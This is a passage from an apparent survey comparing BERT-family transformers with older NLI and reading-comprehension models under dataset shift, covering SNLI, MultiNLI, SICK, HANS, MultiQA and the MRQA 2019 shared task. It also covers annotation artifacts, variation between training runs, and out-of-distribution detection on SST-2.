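Moving between the two datasets is much harder. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2018), in *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks*, trained six models on each dataset and tested them on both. Two, a bidirectional LSTM and a stack of such LSTMs called HBMP, encode the sentences separately. ESIM and KIM use attention between the sentences, and KIM also draws on WordNet, a hand-built database of word meanings. The last two are BERT Base and ESIM with ELMo vectors as input. The final column below, calculated from their results, shows the loss from switching the training dataset while keeping the test set fixed, averaged over the two test sets.

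| Model | SNLI→SNLI | SNLI→MultiNLI | MultiNLI→MultiNLI | MultiNLI→SNLI | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bidirectional LSTM | 86.1 | 55.7 | 73.1 | 63.8 | 19.9 |
| HBMP | 86.6 | 56.3 | 73.2 | 65.3 | 19.1 |
| ESIM | 88.0 | 59.2 | 76.8 | 66.4 | 19.6 |
| KIM | 88.6 | 61.7 | 77.3 | 68.5 | 17.9 |
| ESIM with ELMo | 88.6 | 64.2 | 80.2 | 69.1 | 17.8 |
| BERT Base | 90.4 | 75.5 | 84.0 | 80.4 | 9.3 |

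BERT lost about half as much accuracy as any other model. Its lead over KIM grew from 1.8 percentage points on SNLI to 13.8 on MultiNLI, although a one-point difference is larger on the probit scale near 90 per cent than near 60.

Joint encoding does not seem to be the cause. ESIM compares the two sentences word by word and the plain LSTM does not, yet their average losses were 19.6 and 19.9. On this task, at least, word-by-word comparison raised the accuracy of an LSTM-based model everywhere but did not make it noticeably more robust. This weakens, but does not remove, the suspicion about the STS-B results, because the cosine used there is more rigid than the trained classifiers used here.

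Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also conclude that training on several genres helps, because scores fell less from MultiNLI to SNLI (by 3.6 to 11.1 points) than in the other direction (by 14.9 to 30.4). But these drops compare scores on different test sets, and every model scores higher on SNLI, whose captions are short and concrete. With the test set held fixed, training on the other dataset lowered scores by 10.0 to 22.3 points on SNLI and by 8.5 to 17.6 on MultiNLI, so the loss was larger for models trained on MultiNLI. MultiNLI's smaller training set may explain some of this difference, but the results don't support the idea that training on several genres reduced the loss.

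The older models' scores depend a good deal on who built them. When Williams and colleagues trained on MultiNLI and tested on SNLI, their bidirectional LSTM scored 50.8, 13 points below the one in the table, and their ESIM scored 60.7, against the table's 66.4. BERT scored 80.4 without any SNLI training data, well above all these figures. ESIM came close, at 79.7, only when Williams and colleagues added a fresh random 15 per cent of SNLI to its training data at every pass.

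### Why BERT failed on SICK

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also tested the SNLI-trained models on a third dataset, SICK, where BERT's lead nearly disappeared. Its score fell from 90.4 to 56.9, while the other five models scored between 53.1 and 56.7. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) report in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* that always answering "neutral" on SICK also scores 56.9. The labels are learnable, since the best result they list for a model trained on SICK itself is 84.6.

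A model trained on SNLI has already seen text much like SICK's, because both datasets use captions of Flickr photographs, although SICK also includes some descriptions of videos. The datasets differ in how their pairs were made. SICK's creators applied rules to existing captions to simplify or expand them, paired the results automatically, and then asked people to judge the pairs. Because nobody set out to write contradictions, only 15 per cent of the pairs are contradictions and about 57 per cent are neutral, while SNLI has roughly a third of each label.

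The datasets also differ in what counts as a contradiction. Williams and colleagues discuss the pair "a boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" and "a boat sank in the ...", which is a contradiction if both sentences concern the same boat and neutral if they concern two. SNLI's workers wrote hypotheses about the scene in the premise, so its labels assume a single scene, and two captions that describe different states of affairs count as a contradiction. SICK's labels are closer to logical contradiction. In one SICK pair, a young child is running over fallen leaves in the first sentence and lying on a gravel road in the second. BERT predicted a contradiction, which would be reasonable in SNLI, but SICK's label is neutral.

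Some of BERT's errors on SICK are mistakes under either labelling standard, such as labelling "There is no one typing" and "Someone is typing on a keyboard" as neutral. Still, the change in labelling must account for much of the loss, because better models scored barely higher on SICK. In Zhou and colleagues' ten-run experiment, average SICK scores ranged from 55.6 for ESIM to 57.8 for the large RoBERTa, even though RoBERTa led ESIM by 12.7 points on matched MultiNLI.

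SNLI and MultiNLI therefore differ mainly in their text, while SNLI and SICK differ mainly in how the text is labelled. BERT halved the loss between SNLI and MultiNLI but did not reduce it between SNLI and SICK. This would be expected if pretraining prepares a model for unfamiliar text, since a model cannot learn from unlabelled text that SICK's judges would apply a stricter rule. SICK is also only partly a test of domain shift, because the task changed somewhat too.

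### Fourteen test sets and a random forest

In *Reliable Evaluations for Natural Language Inference based on a Unified Cross-dataset Benchmark*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020) trained models on SNLI and averaged their accuracy over fourteen other test sets to avoid depending on any one dataset. These include both halves of MultiNLI, SICK, school science questions, and several sets that other researchers converted from tasks such as working out what a pronoun refers to. Some of the test sets have only two labels, "entailed" and "not entailed".

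One baseline is a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. Its only inputs are 19 handcrafted measures of how similar the two sentences are: the overlap of short word sequences, the difference in length, several fuzzy string-matching scores, and distances between the averaged word vectors.

| Model | SNLI | Average of 14 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority class | 32.8 | 47.1 | −14.3 |
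| Random forest | 54.0 | 53.2 | 0.8 |
| LSTM | 72.7 | 49.0 | 23.7 |
| InferSent (a larger LSTM) | 83.7 | 52.7 | 31.0 |
| ESIM | 87.5 | 56.0 | 31.5 |
| BERT Base | 90.6 | 62.2 | 28.4 |

Measured by the drop in accuracy from SNLI to the new datasets, the random forest is by far the most robust of the trained models. It lost 0.8 points and BERT lost 28.4, yet BERT was still 9 points more accurate on the new datasets. The forest's features are too crude to pick up SNLI's peculiarities, so little of its accuracy depended on them. The LSTM's absolute drop was likewise smaller than BERT's because the LSTM was much less accurate on SNLI, although Zhang and colleagues describe BERT's drop as the smallest of the neural networks in both absolute and relative terms.

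The random forest beat the LSTM and InferSent on the new datasets, which is a fair criticism of both. The value of these averages depends on what a constant answer would score. The majority-class baseline of 47.1 is too low. Its results on single datasets, such as 5.9 on one and 26.1 on another, are consistent with a program that gives "neutral" or "not entailed" as its answer everywhere, even where that label is rare. Choosing the most common label in each dataset would average about 52.6, based on the label shares that Zhang and colleagues list. The random forest barely exceeds that figure, while ESIM exceeds it by 3.4 points and BERT by 9.6. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because they were not given the label frequencies of the new datasets, although Zhang and colleagues did use held-out data from those datasets to decide when to stop training.

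BERT's lead over ESIM also varied between datasets. It was 11.5 points on matched MultiNLI, 10.5 on the science questions and 9.7 on RTE, a collection of older entailment challenges. ESIM scored slightly higher on SICK, and both models scored about 52 per cent on the two pronoun datasets, which offer a two-way choice. On five of the fourteen datasets, BERT scored below the baseline that always answers "neutral" or "not entailed". The average of 62.2 therefore combines several shifts that BERT handled fairly well with several tasks it had not learned from SNLI.

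### Annotation artifacts

Another reason for the large gaps is that annotation artifacts inflate SNLI scores. These are patterns that dataset builders accidentally leave in the data and that let a model predict the label without doing the task. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premises, it should do no better than guessing. It scored 67.0 per cent on SNLI, where always choosing the most common label gives 34.3 per cent, and 53.9 per cent on matched MultiNLI, where that gives 35.4 per cent.

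The clues come from shortcuts workers take when they have to write many hypotheses quickly. To write something that must be true, they often make the premise vaguer, so that a dog becomes an "animal" and a beach becomes "outdoors". To write something that might be true, they add a purpose or a cause. Given a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker added that she did so to help provide for her family. To write something false, they add a negation or say that someone is sleeping, which rules out nearly any activity. Length is another clue, because neutral hypotheses in SNLI tend to be longer than entailed ones. The instructions may have encouraged some of this, since SNLI's worked example turns two dogs running through a field into "animals outdoors".

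SNLI's test set was built by the same procedure as its training set, so a model that has learned these clues scores higher on both. On a dataset built another way, it loses this advantage, in addition to any accuracy it loses because the text is different. The hypothesis-only classifier isolates this effect. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, it scored 66.9 on SNLI but averaged 45.8 on the fourteen other datasets, below even the majority-class baseline. It scored 43.7 on matched MultiNLI, 12 points above the baseline, and 34.3 on SICK, 22 points below it. SNLI and MultiNLI evidently share some artifacts, so transfer between them probably understates how much a model relies on these clues.

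Zhang and colleagues also tested ways to train a model to ignore the clues. The most successful one first trains a hypothesis-only model and then trains the main model on what the first leaves unexplained. Applied to a bidirectional LSTM, this method lowered accuracy on SNLI from 79.6 to 71.3 and raised the average on the other datasets from 49.4 to 52.7. The LSTM had therefore learned some patterns that helped on SNLI but reduced its accuracy on other datasets.

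Artifacts inflate every model's ID score, so they alone do not explain why BERT lost less accuracy than ESIM between SNLI and MultiNLI, though BERT might have relied on them less. Gururangan and colleagues split SNLI's test set into easy pairs, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard pairs, which it got wrong. Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 88.3% on SNLI overall to 75.0% on the hard pairs for ESIM, from 91.2% to 81.3% for BERT Base, and from 93.1% to 84.4% for the large RoBERTa. Although the drop shrinks from 13.3 points for ESIM to 8.7 for RoBERTa, each model's error rate slightly more than doubled. The pretrained models were more accurate on both sets, but this test gives little reason to think that they depended less on artifacts.

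### HANS and the variation between training runs

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, looked for a different kind of shortcut, one based on the relation between the two sentences. They suspected that models trained on MultiNLI learn to predict entailment whenever the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. This rule gives the right answer for the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", but the wrong answer if the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge". In MultiNLI's training set, 2,158 pairs support the rule and only 261 contradict it. About half of those 261 have a negation in the premise that a model could use as a clue instead.

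To test this they built HANS, a set of 30,000 pairs generated from templates. It covers the word-overlap shortcut and two narrower versions of it. One assumes that a premise entails any unbroken run of its words, and the other that it entails any complete clause or phrase within it. Half of the pairs are entailed, so the shortcuts give the right answer, and half are not. HANS is a diagnostic test and not a sample of any real source of text, so a score on it indicates what a model has learned without predicting how it would do on, say, letters. These are the accuracies on the pairs where the shortcuts fail; answering at random would score 50:

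| Model | MultiNLI | Word overlap | Run of words | Clause or phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable attention (ignores word order) | 72 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN (uses a parse tree) | 67 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT Base | 84 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

All four models almost always answered "entailment". BERT did best on word overlap, but still scored far below chance. McCoy and colleagues say they cannot tell whether its pretraining or its architecture explains this advantage. The failure came mainly from the training data, since both BERT and ESIM reached about 100 per cent after training on MultiNLI plus 30,000 pairs built from the same templates.

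BERT's 16 per cent came from one training run, and a later experiment showed that a single run is weak evidence here. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT Base on MultiNLI a hundred times. All the runs used the same pretrained weights, examples and settings, and differed only in the random starting weights of the small output layer and the order of the examples.

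| Test pairs | Lowest run | Mean | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI, matched | 83.6 | 84 | 84.8 |
| HANS, word overlap, not entailed | 5 | 28 | 55 |
| HANS, run of words, not entailed | 1 | 5 | 14 |
| HANS, clause or phrase, not entailed | 3 | 13 | 24 |
| HANS, subject and object swapped | 0 | 19 | 66 |

The last row covers the word-overlap pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". On average, any two of the hundred models gave the same label to 93 per cent of the MultiNLI pairs. On the swapped pairs, one model got every answer wrong and another got two-thirds right. The original HANS study reported 0 per cent for BERT on these pairs, but that score was partly due to the particular run.

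This result is a problem for the explanation based on ID accuracy. These models had the same architecture, the same pretraining and almost the same ID score, but their scores on part of HANS differed by 50 points or more, so none of these three factors can determine OOD accuracy on a test like that. McCoy and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning has many solutions that fit MultiNLI equally well, and that chance decides which one a run reaches. Later work described in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) supports this. The runs that handled word overlap relatively well and the runs that failed on it lie in separate basins of the training loss, with higher loss between them.

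The differences between kinds of model are larger than the variation between runs. Over the ten runs by Zhou and colleagues, overall accuracy on HANS averaged 49.9 for ESIM and 62.3 for BERT Base, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 1.5. ESIM was at chance in every run, since answering "entailment" for every example scores 50.

It would be wrong to assume that scores vary this much under every shift. Let cᵢ be 1 if a model gets pair i right and 0 otherwise. Over repeated runs, the variance of its accuracy on N pairs is

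Var(accuracy) = (1/N²) × [Σᵢ Var(cᵢ) + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cov(cᵢ, cⱼ)].

If the pairs vary independently, the second sum is zero and the errors largely average out. HANS has 1,000 swapped pairs, and with a mean accuracy of 19 per cent, independent answers would give a standard deviation of at most 1.2 points. The actual standard deviation over the hundred runs was 17 points. The pairs come from one template, so a model that changes its answer to one tends to change its answer to the rest. The 1,000 pairs therefore provide little more information than a handful would. Zhou and colleagues found that the second sum accounts for most of the instability on the test sets they studied.

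Pairs that people wrote one at a time are less alike, and scores on them vary less between runs. BERT Base's standard deviation over ten runs was 0.2 points on mismatched MultiNLI and 0.3 on SICK, whose pairs were generated by rules but from varied captions. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis report a single score for each model, and nobody has measured how much MultiNLI scores vary between runs when models are trained only on SNLI. But BERT led the next best model by 11.3 points in that setting, a lead that could be due to chance only if scores varied many times more than they did on mismatched MultiNLI or SICK.

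## Reading comprehension across news sources and question datasets

An NLI model chooses among three labels, whereas an extractive reading comprehension model has to mark the span of a passage that answers a question. A 150-word passage contains more than 11,000 possible spans, so guessing almost never works.

The exact-match score ignores punctuation and articles. F1 treats the model's answer and the reference answer as unordered collections of words. If P is the share of the model's words that occur in the reference, and R is the share of the reference's words that the model included, then

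F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

In *SQuAD* (2016), which introduced the dataset of the same name, human answers scored 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1. Most mismatches were over inessential words, as with "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough". If the longer phrase is the reference, the shorter one has 100% precision and 50% recall, so it gets an F1 of 67% and an exact match of zero.

The older models in these comparisons descend from BiDAF, which Seo, Kembhavi and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Bi-Directional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension*. BiDAF gives each word a fixed GloVe vector and a second vector computed from its letters, and runs LSTMs over the question and the passage. It scores the similarity of every passage word to every question word and uses these scores to compute attention weights in both directions. The weights mark the question words relevant to each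 passage word and the passage words closest to the question. Further LSTM layers process the result and give each position the probabilities that the answer starts and ends there. The model outputs the span with the highest product of start and end probabilities.

DocQA, from *Simple and Effective Multi-Paragraph Reading Comprehension* (Clark and Gardner, 2017), keeps this design but replaces the LSTMs with GRUs, a similar recurrent network, and adds a self-attention layer over the passage. Both models compare the question with the passage word by word, as BERT does, so separate encoding, which makes the STS-B results harder to interpret, is not a problem here.

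### CNN and the Daily Mail

*ReCoRD* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2018) contains questions generated automatically from news articles. Each passage is the opening of an article plus the editors' bullet-point summary, and the question is a later sentence from the same article with one name removed. In an article about a lawsuit over "Stairway to Heaven", for instance, the model has to work out that parts of the song allegedly sound like "Taurus". Hendrycks and colleagues split the dataset by news outlet and published these exact-match scores. The last two columns, calculated from the others, show the loss on a fixed test set.

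| Model | CNN→CNN | CNN→Daily Mail | Daily Mail→Daily Mail | Daily Mail→CNN | Loss on Daily Mail text | Loss on CNN text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DocQA | 39.0 | 29.7 | 30.8 | 36.9 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| DistilBERT | 45.0 | 34.8 | 36.7 | 43.9 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| BERT Base | 53.2 | 46.7 | 48.2 | 51.8 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| BERT Large | 67.2 | 59.8 | 61.2 | 65.5 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| RoBERTa | 71.5 | 72.2 | 73.0 | 73.0 | 0.8 | −1.5 |

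The CNN and Daily Mail split provides no evidence that BERT is more robust than DocQA. After training on CNN, DocQA dropped 9.3 points on the Daily Mail and BERT Base dropped 6.6. But both models also scored higher on CNN after training on the Daily Mail, so the Daily Mail questions are harder for them, as Hendrycks and colleagues suspect. When only the training source changed and the test set stayed the same, DocQA lost 1.1 and 2.1 points and BERT Base lost 1.5 and 1.4. Averaged over the two directions, the first four models in the table all lost about a point and a half.

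RoBERTa's score did not fall on average, and it is the only model for which the Daily Mail was not the harder source. Size does not explain this, since BERT Large is about as big and scored 6 points lower on the Daily Mail than on CNN when trained on each. The news articles in RoBERTa's pretraining text may have prepared it for both outlets. Another possibility is that the pretraining text included some of the test articles. A ReCoRD question is a sentence from a published article with a name missing, and RoBERTa was pretrained to fill in missing words, so it would already have trained on those sentences. Hendrycks and colleagues do not report checking for this overlap.

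DocQA's low scores are also partly due to how the dataset was made. Zhang, Liu and colleagues generated 770,000 questions, then discarded the 68 per cent that a model called SAN could answer. SAN shares many components with DocQA, so the remaining questions are ones that a similar model could not answer. This filtering exaggerates BERT's lead in accuracy on both outlets. On the full test set, adding ELMo's pretrained vectors raised DocQA's exact match from 38.5 to 45.4. QANet, which uses a transformer without language-model pretraining, scored 36.5, and people scored 91.3.

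### Ten question datasets in MultiQA

Performance drops far more when models move between separately built question datasets. Talmor and Berant (2019), in *MULTIQA*, trained DocQA and BERT Base on 75,000 examples from each of several datasets and tested them on the others with no further training. Crowd workers wrote SQuAD's questions while looking at a Wikipedia paragraph, and NewsQA's questions are about CNN articles. HotpotQA's questions require facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. SearchQA pairs clues from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* with snippets from Google's results. TriviaQA consists of quiz questions, which Talmor and Berant paired with either Google snippets or Wikipedia pages.

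These are some of their exact-match scores, with the scores of the same models trained on the test dataset for comparison:

| Trained on → tested on | DocQA | BERT Base | DocQA, trained on test dataset | BERT Base, trained on test dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsQA → SQuAD | 41.9 | 60.4 | 68.0 | 78.0 |
| HotpotQA → SQuAD | 38.3 | 54.5 | 68.0 | 78.0 |
| SearchQA → SQuAD | 17.4 | 23.3 | 68.0 | 78.0 |
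| SQuAD → NewsQA | 23.4 | 31.8 | 36.5 | 46.0 |
| SearchQA → NewsQA | 10.8 | 12.7 | 36.5 | 46.0 |
| SearchQA → TriviaQA (snippets) | 50.3 | 53.2 | 58.9 | 60.7 |
| TriviaQA (snippets) → SearchQA | 38.5 | 39.2 | 51.3 | 52.2 |
| SQuAD → SearchQA | 9.5 | 8.4 | 51.3 | 52.2 |
| SQuAD → TriviaQA (Wikipedia) | 20.9 | 33.4 | 41.6 | 50.1 |

The training dataset mattered much more than the model. SearchQA and the snippet version of TriviaQA transferred well to each other, because both ask trivia questions about web snippets. SQuAD and NewsQA also transferred fairly well, especially with BERT. A BERT trained on SQuAD answered only 8.4 per cent of SearchQA's questions correctly. A DocQA also trained on SQuAD did slightly better, and one trained on TriviaQA snippets did far better.

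Talmor and Berant conclude that BERT substantially improves generalization, and report an average improvement of 21.2 per cent over DocQA. This is a relative gain in OOD scores, not a reduction in the loss from shift. Across the 28 published transfers among the six training sets (counting TriviaQA's two versions separately), BERT averaged 27.3 and DocQA 21.3. When the models were trained on the test set's own dataset, the corresponding averages were 51.6 and 46.2. BERT therefore led by 5.4 points without a shift and 6.0 with one. On a fixed test set, the shift lowered scores by an average of 24.3 points for BERT and 24.9 for DocQA. BERT did somewhat better proportionally, keeping 53 per cent of its score while DocQA kept 46. The difference between their losses in points is much smaller than in the transfer between SNLI and MultiNLI, where BERT lost half as many points as the older models.

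The average combines cases where BERT lost fewer points than DocQA with cases where it lost more. Training on NewsQA instead of SQuAD lowered BERT's score on SQuAD by 17.6 points and DocQA's by 26.1. Training on SearchQA instead of NewsQA lowered BERT's score on NewsQA by 33.3 points and DocQA's by 25.7. In the second case both models ended up scoring little above 10, and BERT had started from a higher score. BERT seems to have kept its advantage when the test questions resembled the training questions, but lost most of it otherwise.

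Five smaller datasets, which Talmor and Berant used only for testing in this experiment, support the same conclusion. BERT's best score on each exceeded DocQA's best by only 1.4 to 3.4 points. In one of them, WikiHop, each question consists of an entity and a relation from a database rather than a natural-language sentence. BERT scored at most 12.6 on WikiHop without training on it, but around 50 after further training on up to 15,000 of its examples, so the obstacle was mostly the form of the questions.

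Talmor and Berant also observe that BERT helped more on Wikipedia and news text than on web snippets. They suggest that BERT works best on passages like those in its pretraining corpus, which includes Wikipedia. Results on TriviaQA support this, because its Wikipedia and snippet versions share the same questions, yet BERT's lead over DocQA was larger on the Wikipedia version. When the models were trained and tested on the same version, BERT led by 8.5 points on Wikipedia and 1.8 on snippets. Across four transfers from other datasets to each version, its average lead was 9.1 points on Wikipedia and 5.4 on snippets. The length and layout of the passages could also contribute, because a list of snippets is not continuous prose.

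More labelled data helped, but only modestly on most datasets. Talmor and Berant trained BERT on examples drawn from five datasets. Increasing the number of examples from 37,000 to 375,000 raised scores on the five smaller datasets by 26 per cent on average. Most of that average comes from DROP, a dataset of quantitative questions, where exact match rose from 6.3 to 11.3. Scores on the other four rose by only 8 to 17 per cent.

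### BERT and ELMo trained on SQuAD

DocQA's word vectors are its only pretrained part. In *Learning and Evaluating General Linguistic Intelligence*, Yogatama, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues (2019) compared BERT Base with a model more of which is pretrained than in DocQA. This model is a BiDAF network whose input comes from ELMo, which is about as large as BERT Base. They trained both on SQuAD and tested them on four other datasets. In QuAC, a student asks a teacher about a Wikipedia article. QA-SRL asks who did what in a single sentence, and QA-ZRE turns database relations into questions such as where someone studied. The table gives F1 scores. The last two columns come from a separate experiment, in which both systems were trained on all five question datasets and two NLI datasets together.

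| Test dataset | BERT, SQuAD only | ELMo, SQuAD only | BERT, all datasets | ELMo, all datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 86.5 | 81.8 | 85.4 | 78.3 |
| TriviaQA | 35.6 | 32.9 | 72.5 | 57.1 |
| QuAC | 56.2 | 45.0 | 60.0 | 54.3 |
| QA-SRL | 77.5 | 68.7 | 85.0 | 67.3 |
| QA-ZRE | 55.3 | 60.2 | 88.2 | 88.5 |

BERT led the pretrained LSTM by 4.7 points on SQuAD and by an average of 4.5 on the four new datasets. Its lead grew on QuAC and QA-SRL and shrank on TriviaQA, and it trailed by 4.9 points on QA-ZRE. The TriviaQA test has only 300 questions, too few to distinguish a score of 35.6 from one of 32.9. The QA-ZRE result is harder to dismiss because that test has almost 5,000 questions, but Yogatama and colleagues don't explain it. Overall, BERT's lead was not consistently larger on the new datasets than on SQuAD.

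The joint-training scores roughly show how well each system could have done with examples from the target dataset. By that standard, BERT lost only 3.8 points on QuAC and 7.5 on QA-SRL, but 36.9 on TriviaQA and 32.9 on QA-ZRE. ELMo's losses are smaller on average, but this method understates them because joint training lowered ELMo's SQuAD score more than BERT's.

Yogatama and colleagues also trained a transformer with BERT's architecture on SQuAD, starting from random weights. It reached an F1 of 14.9, so it had little skill to transfer to other datasets.

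### The MRQA 2019 shared task

*MRQA 2019 Shared Task* (Fisch, Talmor and colleagues, 2019) describes the design and results of a 2019 competition on this kind of transfer, run by the workshop on Machine Reading for Question Answering (MRQA). Teams trained their systems on the five large datasets from MultiQA plus Natural Questions, which consists of real Google queries. The organizers then tested each system on twelve other datasets, including biomedical abstracts, film plots, school examinations, children's stories and lecture transcripts. Teams had development examples for six of the twelve and did not know what the other six were.

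These are average F1 scores for the two baselines and the six systems whose teams described them:

| System | Pretrained model | Six training datasets | Twelve new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-Net (Baidu) | XLNet and ERNIE 2.0 | 84.1 | 72.5 |
| Delphi (Apple) | XLNet | 82.3 | 70.8 |
| HLTC (Hong Kong University of Science and Technology) | XLNet | 81.0 | 69.0 |
| CLER (Fuji Xerox) | BERT Large | 80.2 | 66.1 |
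| Adv. Train (42Maru and Samsung) | BERT Large | 76.8 | 62.2 |
| Organizers' baseline | BERT Large | 76.3 | 61.8 |
| Organizers' baseline | BERT Base | 74.7 | 58.5 |
| HierAtt (Alexandria University) | BERT Base, frozen | 71.1 | 56.1 |

All of these systems use pretrained transformers, so the competition cannot show whether transformers transfer better than older models. Results did differ widely between transformers, and the choice of pretrained model separated the systems more than anything else. The three best entries all used XLNet, a transformer that learns to predict words in many different orders and was trained on far more text than BERT. The team behind the third entry published no description of its system.

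The teams' other ideas usually had smaller effects. Adv. Train penalized its model for internal representations that revealed which dataset a question came from. This raised F1 by 1.9 points with BERT Base but only 0.4 with BERT Large. Baidu's team tried extra pretraining on science questions and search snippets, and joint training on NLI, but used neither in its final system, which won by combining two different pretrained models (Li, Zhang and colleagues, *D-NET*, 2019). The Hong Kong team's XLNet system beat the BERT Large baseline by 7.2 F1 points (*Generalizing Question Answering System with Pre-trained Language Model Fine-tuning*, 2019). The team also tried a more elaborate output layer, which did not help.

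XLNet was not the only difference, as Apple's entry shows. Its paper, *An Exploration of Data Augmentation and Sampling Techniques for Domain-Agnostic Question Answering* (2019), recommends training on stretches of text that contain no answer. Long passages have to be processed in pieces, and a model trained only on pieces that contain an answer will predict one in every piece. According to Fisch and colleagues, this change improved F1 by up to 1.5 points on the six new datasets with development examples and by up to 4 points on the training datasets.

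D-Net beat the BERT Large baseline by 7.8 points on the training datasets and by 10.7 on the new ones. The larger gap on the new datasets need not mean extra robustness, because the same gap in points is a smaller odds ratio near the middle of the range. If the F1 scores are treated as probabilities, D-Net's odds were 1.64 times the baseline's on the training datasets and 1.63 times on the new ones, which is consistent with the accuracy explanation. The results for HLTC and CLER fit that explanation less well. HLTC, which used XLNet, beat CLER by 0.8 points on the training datasets and by 2.9 on the new ones. However, the two systems also differed in many other ways, including CLER's auxiliary NLI task and its ensemble of three models.

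The organizers then fine-tuned their BERT Large baseline separately on the development examples of six new datasets, using between 674 and 2,948 questions for each. Its F1 rose by 4.6 points on average, but it caught up with D-Net on only one of the six. That dataset consists of questions generated from templates for a limited set of relations, so a few examples cover much of it. On the other five, a better pretrained model helped more than a small labelled sample from the target dataset.

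### What changes between two question datasets

None of these transfers changes the text alone. Fisch and colleagues list the source of the passages, the source of the questions and the relation between the two as separate ways in which their datasets differ. A few examples, with the average passage length after the organizers cut long passages to 800 tokens:

| Dataset | Origin of the questions | Passages | Average tokens |
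|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | crowd workers who saw the passage | Wikipedia | 137 |
| NewsQA | crowd workers who saw only a headline and summary | CNN articles | 599 |
| TriviaQA | quiz websites | web search results | 784 |
| Natural Questions | Google users | Wikipedia | 153 |
| BioASQ | biomedical experts | scientific abstracts | 248 |

NewsQA uses journalism instead of encyclopedia prose, its passages are four times as long as SQuAD's, and the people who wrote its questions had not read the articles. Someone who writes a question while looking at a paragraph tends to reuse its words, so matching words works better on SQuAD than on NewsQA. If a model's score falls when it moves from SQuAD to NewsQA, the drop does not show which of these differences caused it.

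Sorting datasets by type does not solve the problem, because the types overlap. Fisch and colleagues found that D-Net beat the BERT Large baseline by 12.0 points on educational and scientific passages and by 11.1 on Wikipedia. But experts wrote the questions for all four educational and scientific datasets and for none of the Wikipedia ones. Twelve datasets are not enough to estimate the separate effects of at least three properties that vary together.

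Annotators also follow different conventions about how much text to mark as the answer. In Yogatama and colleagues' results for BERT, F1 exceeded exact match by 8 points on SQuAD and by 22 on TriviaQA (35.6 against 13.4). The SQuAD-trained model evidently often marked text that overlapped with the right answer without matching it. Exact match counts these answers as failures, although some might satisfy the person asking.

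Results also depend on how the data is prepared. Talmor and Berant also trained BERT Base on SQuAD and tested it on TriviaQA, but they used Wikipedia pages or short snippets where Yogatama and colleagues used the dataset's web section. They obtained an exact match of 33.4 or 37.8, depending on the passages, compared with 13.4 for Yogatama and colleagues. Both gaps between the studies are larger than BERT's lead over the older model in either study.

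A few experiments change the source of the text but keep the questions, or the procedure for producing them, the same. The ReCoRD split uses one automatic procedure for both outlets, and the losses there were under 2.2 points. Talmor and Berant kept TriviaQA's questions and changed only the passages. Training BERT on Google snippets instead of Wikipedia pages lowered its score on the Wikipedia version by 6.8 points, and training it on Wikipedia pages instead of snippets lowered its score on the snippet version by 12.3 points. Training on SQuAD, which also uses Wikipedia but has different questions, lowered the score on the Wikipedia version by 16.7 points. The questions may therefore matter more than the source of the text, although SQuAD's passages are also much shorter. Talmor and Berant did not publish the fixed-question experiment for DocQA, so it cannot be used to compare BERT with DocQA.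 Miller and colleagues' new SQuAD test sets keep the question-writing procedure and change the source of the passages, and they allow such comparisons for many more models.

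## Confidence on unfamiliar text and tolerance of wrong labels

Robustness includes more than accuracy on text from a new source. A developer may also want a classifier to be less confident about text unlike its training data, so that a person can check the doubtful cases. If some training labels are wrong, the developer will want the classifier to learn the task anyway. Researchers have compared the same model families in both respects.

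### Detecting text from outside the task

A sentiment classifier gives each of two classes a probability, and its confidence is the larger one. The probabilities always add up to 1, so the classifier picks a class even for a newsgroup post about motorcycles. Hendrycks and colleagues tested whether its confidence is lower on such text. This problem differs from domain shift because most of these texts are not reviews and have no correct label.

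They trained each model on SST-2 and gave every text x the anomaly score

score(x) = −max p(y | x), with the maximum taken over the classes y,

which is higher when the model is less confident. They computed it for SST-2's test sentences and for texts from five other datasets: newsgroup posts (20 Newsgroups), image captions (Multi30K), sentences from a translation dataset (WMT16), and the joined sentence pairs of RTE and SNLI.

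To get the false alarm rate, they set the threshold so that 95 per cent of the outside texts score above it, and then counted the share of SST-2 sentences that also do. Random scores would give a rate of 95 per cent. The second measure, AUROC, is the probability that an outside text gets a higher anomaly score than an SST-2 sentence, so random scores give 50 and perfect separation gives 100. These are the averages over the five datasets:

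| Model | False alarm rate (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Bag-of-words | 88.4 | 54.2 |
| Averaged word2vec | 86.2 | 51.8 |
| Averaged GloVe | 76.9 | 64.5 |
| LSTM, word2vec | 92.2 | 49.3 |
| LSTM, GloVe | 85.4 | 60.4 |
| ConvNet, word2vec | 66.9 | 69.5 |
| ConvNet, GloVe | 63.1 | 72.5 |
| DistilBERT | 42.5 | 83.1 |
| BERT Base | 33.0 | 88.1 |
| BERT Large | 30.5 | 88.4 |
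| RoBERTa | 43.0 | 88.7 |

The transformers detected unfamiliar text better than the older models, by more than 10 AUROC points even in the closest case. Accuracy on SST-2 does not explain the ranking of the older models. The two LSTMs were more accurate on it than the ConvNets, but the ConvNets were much better detectors with the same word embeddings.

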